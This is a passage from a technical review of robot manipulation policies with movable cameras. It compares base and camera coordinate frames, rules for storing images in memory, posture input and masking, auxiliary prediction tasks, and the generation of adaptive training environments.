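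Suppose the camera is 20 centimetres in front of the base and has turned 30 degrees to the left. A cup appears 100 pixels left of the image's centre at a depth of 50 centimetres. If the focal length is 500 pixels, the cup is 50 × 100/500 = 10 centimetres to the left of the camera's line of sight. Ignoring height, its position relative to the base is

forward: 20 + 50 × cos 30° − 10 × sin 30° = 58 cm

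left: 50 × sin 30° + 10 × cos 30° = 34 cm

If the camera turns another 10 degrees to the left, the cup is 51 centimetres ahead of it and 1 centimetre left of its line of sight. The cup has moved about 9 centimetres in the camera's coordinates, but the calculation with the new angle still puts it 58 centimetres forward and 34 centimetres to the left of the base.

Luo and colleagues trained two policies with each kind of coordinates. The table shows success rates, and the visibility gain with unexpected panels:

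| Policy and coordinates | No panel | Panels at the trained stages | Panels at unexpected times | Visibility gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-FAR, relative to base | 52% | 72% | 23% | 34.6% |
| A-FAR, relative to camera | 29% | 56% | 11% | 33.1% |
| ManiFlow, relative to base | 44% | 60% | 19% | 30.3% |
| ManiFlow, relative to camera | 26% | 44% | 14% | 27.1% |

Camera coordinates lowered A-FAR's success in every condition, including those without the unexpected panels described earlier. The policy also received the camera arm's joint angles, which gave it most of what it needed to convert the coordinates itself, but it would have had to learn the conversion from 100 demonstrations per task. Each success rate covers 100 attempts, and the drop without panels is too large for the choice of starting scenes to explain. That drop also appears in both policies, so a lucky training run is a less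 likely explanation.

The conversion needs accurate measurements. In this example, a 2-degree error in the camera's heading would shift the cup's calculated position by nearly 2 centimetres, enough to spoil a precise grasp.

Many VLAs receive only colour images, without depth. For ActiveScale, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the model to estimate where its camera was. The model receives the current image from the movable camera and three earlier ones, about half a second apart. Each image is followed by a camera token, a learned vector that the network processes along with the image. A small extra network uses the processed token to predict nine numbers: three for the camera's position, four for its orientation and two for its field of view. Training penalises errors in these predictions, which encourages the model to relate what it saw from different places. The robot doesn't need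 the extra network when it runs.

Zhou and colleagues tested this design separately from their large training dataset by training three versions on only the demonstrations for each task. They ran each version 20 times per task on a real robot. Adding past images alone helped when the robot had to open a drawer or look under a table. When it had to take a bottle out of a backpack, the extra images lowered its success rate, and the robot sometimes failed to open the backpack. Adding the camera tokens to the past images raised the success rate on all five tasks.

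All three versions already received the current camera pose among the robot's measurements, so the tokens mainly added information about earlier poses. Supplying the measured earlier poses might have worked as well, but the ablation didn't include that version.

### When the view is gone

Once a robot looks away, it needs a record of what it found and which steps it has completed. In one *ActiveArena* task, the robot picks up a grey block, reads the colour on its back and puts the block on the matching pad. In an example run, π0.5, which has no memory, kept inspecting the block again and never placed it. MemER, which stores selected past images, used the colour it had seen to choose the pad. In another task, π0.5 kept picking up a block it had already put in position.

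During a search, the robot also needs to remember where it was looking, because a picture of bare table doesn't show whether the left or right side was empty. *ActiveArena*'s best policy therefore stores each past image with the robot's posture at that moment: the positions of its arms, grippers, torso and head. The next table compares versions of this policy:

| Version | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
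|---|---|---|
| Posture but no memory | 27.4% | 6.1% |
| 12 past images, no posture | 50.9% | 16.9% |
| 12 past images with posture, stored at regular intervals | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| Up to 12 past images with posture, stored when the predicted subtask changes | 28.1% | 16.0% |
| Past images with posture, selected by a planner | 61.0% | 45.5% |

In the changed scenes, memory and posture each helped little without the other. The CoMe-VLA tests described earlier suggest the same, since that robot did much better when it remembered both images and postures than when it remembered only one.

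The rule for storing images mattered as much as having a memory. The best rule stores one image after every 16-step action chunk, or about once a second. A second rule stores an image when the network predicts that a new subtask has begun, such as when the robot has grasped a hammer and must find the block to hit. A third stores an image when a gripper opens or closes, or when the head, torso or hand starts moving, stops moving or turns sharply.

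Storing images at predicted subtask changes can fail because the prediction comes too early or too late. Even with perfect timing, this method would miss most of a search, because the robot may look in several empty places during one subtask. In changed scenes, the policy with this rule completed 54.4% of the simplest searches, compared with 70.8% for regular storage. It completed none of the tasks in which the robot had to handle something to reveal information, while regular storage completed 27.2%. The movement-based rule stored redundant images whenever the robot's control was jittery, and it usually performed worse with a larger memory.

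With regular storage, doubling the memory from 6 to 12 images improved performance in six of the ten combinations of task type and scene. The largest gains came in changed scenes, on tasks that required both searching and carrying.

Such a simple rule may have worked so well because the training demonstrations were short. They lasted 166 steps on average, and 12 images at 16-step intervals reach back 192 steps, so the policy could store images from the whole of a typical task and rarely had to discard any that mattered. A robot that works for an hour would have to discard many more, and storing images at regular intervals might then lose its advantage.

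One way to choose which images to keep is to use a planner, a separate model with 2 billion parameters. It uses the current image and up to 12 recent ones to identify the current subtask and select the images to keep. A second network then controls the robot using the selected images and the name of the subtask. This version's success rate was about 2 percentage points below that of regular storage in both kinds of scene, a gap that could be due to chance, but it reduced the peak graphics memory needed to train the control network by 46%.

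The planner learned to keep images from just after a subtask change, much like the subtask rule that reached only 16.0%, so storing only a few images can't be the main reason the rule did badly. The planner can look back over several images before choosing which to keep, while the rule has to decide immediately. But the planner also sees recent images when it names the subtask, so the robot benefits from more memory than just the images it keeps.

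Parts of a policy unrelated to memory can have equally large effects. The output network in *ActiveArena*'s best policy predicts all the numbers in an action chunk directly. Replacing it with one that gradually refines random noise cut success in changed scenes from 47.6% to 13.4%, and using one that produces actions as a sequence of symbols cut it to 12.0%. If two robots differ in both memory and output network, the difference in their success could therefore come mostly from the output networks.

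### Should the policy know its own posture?

In *ActiveArena*, supplying the robot's posture nearly tripled success in changed scenes. Luo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they randomly hid the posture input 15% of the time while training A-FAR. In tests with unexpected panels, this raised its success rate from 19% to 23% and its visibility gain from 31.1% to 34.6%. They argue that hiding the input discourages a form of causal confusion in which the policy moves the camera whenever the robot's arms reach a certain position.

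The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. *ActiveArena* removed posture completely, while A-FAR always receives it during tests. Even when the input was hidden in training, the robot used the camera arm's joint angles to convert points into base coordinates. Posture may be useful but still cause problems if a policy learns to rely on it too much. The evidence from A-FAR is weak, though, because its success rose by only four attempts in 100, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about half the time.

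*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of overreliance. The researchers trained each policy five times on eight simulated tasks. Policies that received only camera images succeeded 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% for those that also received posture.

To find out when posture input hurt performance, Lu and colleagues ran an images-only policy on an assembly task and replaced its actions for ten steps with those of the policy that received both images and posture. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it clearly hurt performance when the robot had to locate the base or fit the parts together, which is when it most needs to look.

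They attribute the harm from posture data to how the network learns. Posture is a short list of precise numbers, so the network quickly learns to predict the demonstrated actions from it. This leaves less error for the image-processing part to learn from. Their method estimates when the robot's motion is about to change and slows learning in the posture-processing part at those steps. Policies trained this way with both posture and images succeeded 80.7% of the time, more often than those given only images. Hiding posture at random instead gave 73.3%, which undid the harm but added little benefit.

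*SLA* (2026) tested how often to hide posture during training, using a VLA on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. In randomised scenes, success was 20.7% when posture was never hidden, 72.3% when it was hidden in a quarter of the training examples, 41.3% in half, 51.6% in three quarters and 50.9% in all of them. This uneven pattern suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, so a quarter may not be the best rate. *La-JEPA* (2026) hid posture 10% of the time in the same simulator and gained only about 4 points.

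Removing the posture input completely can work if the images show enough. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. With posture input, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at that height and in none at 72 or 90 centimetres. When the researchers shifted the reported hand height to match the new table, it succeeded every time, which shows that the posture input had caused the failures. Without posture input, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at 72 centimetres and in 17 at 90 centimetres. With two wide-angle cameras on each wrist, and still no posture input, it succeeded in 29 at 90 centimetres.

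This approach also depends on how the policy represents its actions. Zhao and colleagues' policy predicts how far to move the hand from its current position, so the same image can lead to the same movement at any table height. If it predicted changes in joint angles, the same change would move the hand differently at each height.

| Test | Posture always supplied | Sometimes hidden in training | Never supplied in training |
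|---|---|---|---|
| *ActiveArena*, changed scenes | 47.6% | Not tested | 16.9% |
| Luo and colleagues, unexpected panels | 19% | 23% | Not tested |
| *SLA*, randomised scenes | 20.7% | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| Lu and colleagues, eight simulated tasks | 62.8% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, higher table | 0% | Not tested | 57% |

Posture probably helped so much in *ActiveArena* for two reasons. The policy predicts absolute joint positions, so without posture it has to estimate its current joint positions from an image. The camera also moves, and posture shows where it was pointing when each stored image was taken. In *SLA*, the policy predicts hand movements relative to the current pose and has no camera it can aim independently, so it needs posture less.

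The changed scenes in *ActiveArena* were also a lenient test of overreliance on posture. The table height and the robot's workspace stayed the same, so a habit of turning the torso to a certain angle could work as well in the test as in training. Researchers could settle the question by training *ActiveArena*'s policy with posture hidden at different rates, then testing it with objects outside their usual area. Until then, the evidence favours supplying posture to a robot with an active camera and hiding it in a minority of training examples.

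Hiding cameras during training can help in a similar way. *La-JEPA* randomly removed some camera views while always keeping at least one. This raised success in changed scenes by 7.1 points and barely affected it in familiar ones.

### Learning to predict how the scene will move

A policy can also learn about the scene from extra prediction tasks during training. Luo and colleagues trained A-FAR to predict how points in the scene would move. An existing video tracking model estimated how far each of 256 points moved over the next 15 steps (0.6 seconds) of a demonstration. A small network then learned to predict these movements from A-FAR's visual features and the operator's upcoming actions. The robot doesn't need this network or the tracking model when it runs.

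Because the movements are relative to the robot's base, a block resting on the table has zero movement however the camera turns. If a gripper is about to lift the block, the correct prediction is upward movement. The task therefore trains the features to separate changes in the scene from changes in the view. Temporarily hidden points also count, with less weight, so the features have to represent some of what the camera can't currently see.

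The extra prediction task raised success from 61% to 73% with panels at the trained stages, from 43% to 48% with no panel, and from 17% to 19% with unexpected panels. Only the first gain is large, and two equally good policies would differ by that much by chance about 7% of the time. The benefit also depended on a module that lets the network relate points to one another. Without it, the full policy's success at the trained stages fell from 72% to 64%.

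Luo and colleagues also froze A-FAR's features and trained a small network to predict from them whether each point would still be visible 15 steps later. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.84 with A-FAR's features and 0.68 with ManiFlow's. This shows that A-FAR represents upcoming occlusions better, but the two models differ in several ways, so the motion task may not be the only cause.

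Similar prediction tasks have helped policies without an active camera. In *La-JEPA*, training a policy to predict both the future and its actions raised success by 7.0 points in familiar scenes and 3.7 in changed ones. These figures cover 5,000 attempts per condition. On a second benchmark, the gains were only 0.9 and 2.1 points.

*SLA* instead trains a VLA's image features to resemble those of a network that infers 3D structure from pictures. When the model trained on all the available robot data, this raised success in randomised scenes from 48.2% to 72.3%. With 5% of the data, success rose only from 43.8% to 49.2%. More data therefore helped much more when the model also had this 3D training target.

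The evidence that such features help when a camera moves is less clear. On a benchmark that shifts the camera between training and testing, *SLA* succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the original π0.5. An earlier version of the method, which used the 3D target only in the final training stage, reached 70.2%.

### Training environments that target an agent's weaknesses

All the designs above learn from data that researchers chose in advance. Another approach is to create new training environments that target the agent's current weaknesses. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that reached a fridge in one apartment but failed from the same starting point after someone rearranged the furniture. Random layouts might not help much, because many would be too easy for the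 robot to learn anything from them.

Their system works in a loop:

1. The agent tries to reach an object in a simulated home.
2. A language model looks at a floor plan with the agent's path drawn on it. It judges whether the agent succeeded, notes problems such as passing too close to furniture, and suggests what a harder layout should contain.
3. The model then moves or rotates one object at a time, and sees an updated floor plan after each change.
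4. A program checks for collisions. If an object would hit something on the way to its new place, the program leaves it at the last free position.
5. The agent trains in the new layout, and the loop begins again.

Yeo and colleagues built the parts that analyse the path and change the layout, and gave an example of the system creating narrower passages. They did not train an agent on the new layouts or compare them with random ones, so there is no evidence yet that the method makes agents more robust. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, and found that language models sometimes proposed changes that made no spatial sense. Having the model check each updated floor plan caught some of these mistakes.

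Choosing training tasks by the agent's recent progress seems safer than choosing those where it does worst. Yeo and colleagues cite work by Kanitscheider and colleagues (2021), who trained Minecraft agents on tasks where their success rate was changing, which made training considerably more efficient. Yeo and colleagues' generator instead searches for the solvable layout where the current agent does worst. An agent that learns from reward may learn little from such a layout if it fails every time.

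A floor plan also doesn't show where an agent that controls its view has looked. A robot that never looked towards the fridge could take the same path as one that looked but didn't recognise it, although the first needs practice in searching and the second in recognition. To tell them apart, the system would need a record of where the camera pointed and what it showed. It could also use this record to place panels like those in BAVO-Bench at the moments when the policy fails to recover, though the policy would need new demonstrations or a reward to learn from them.
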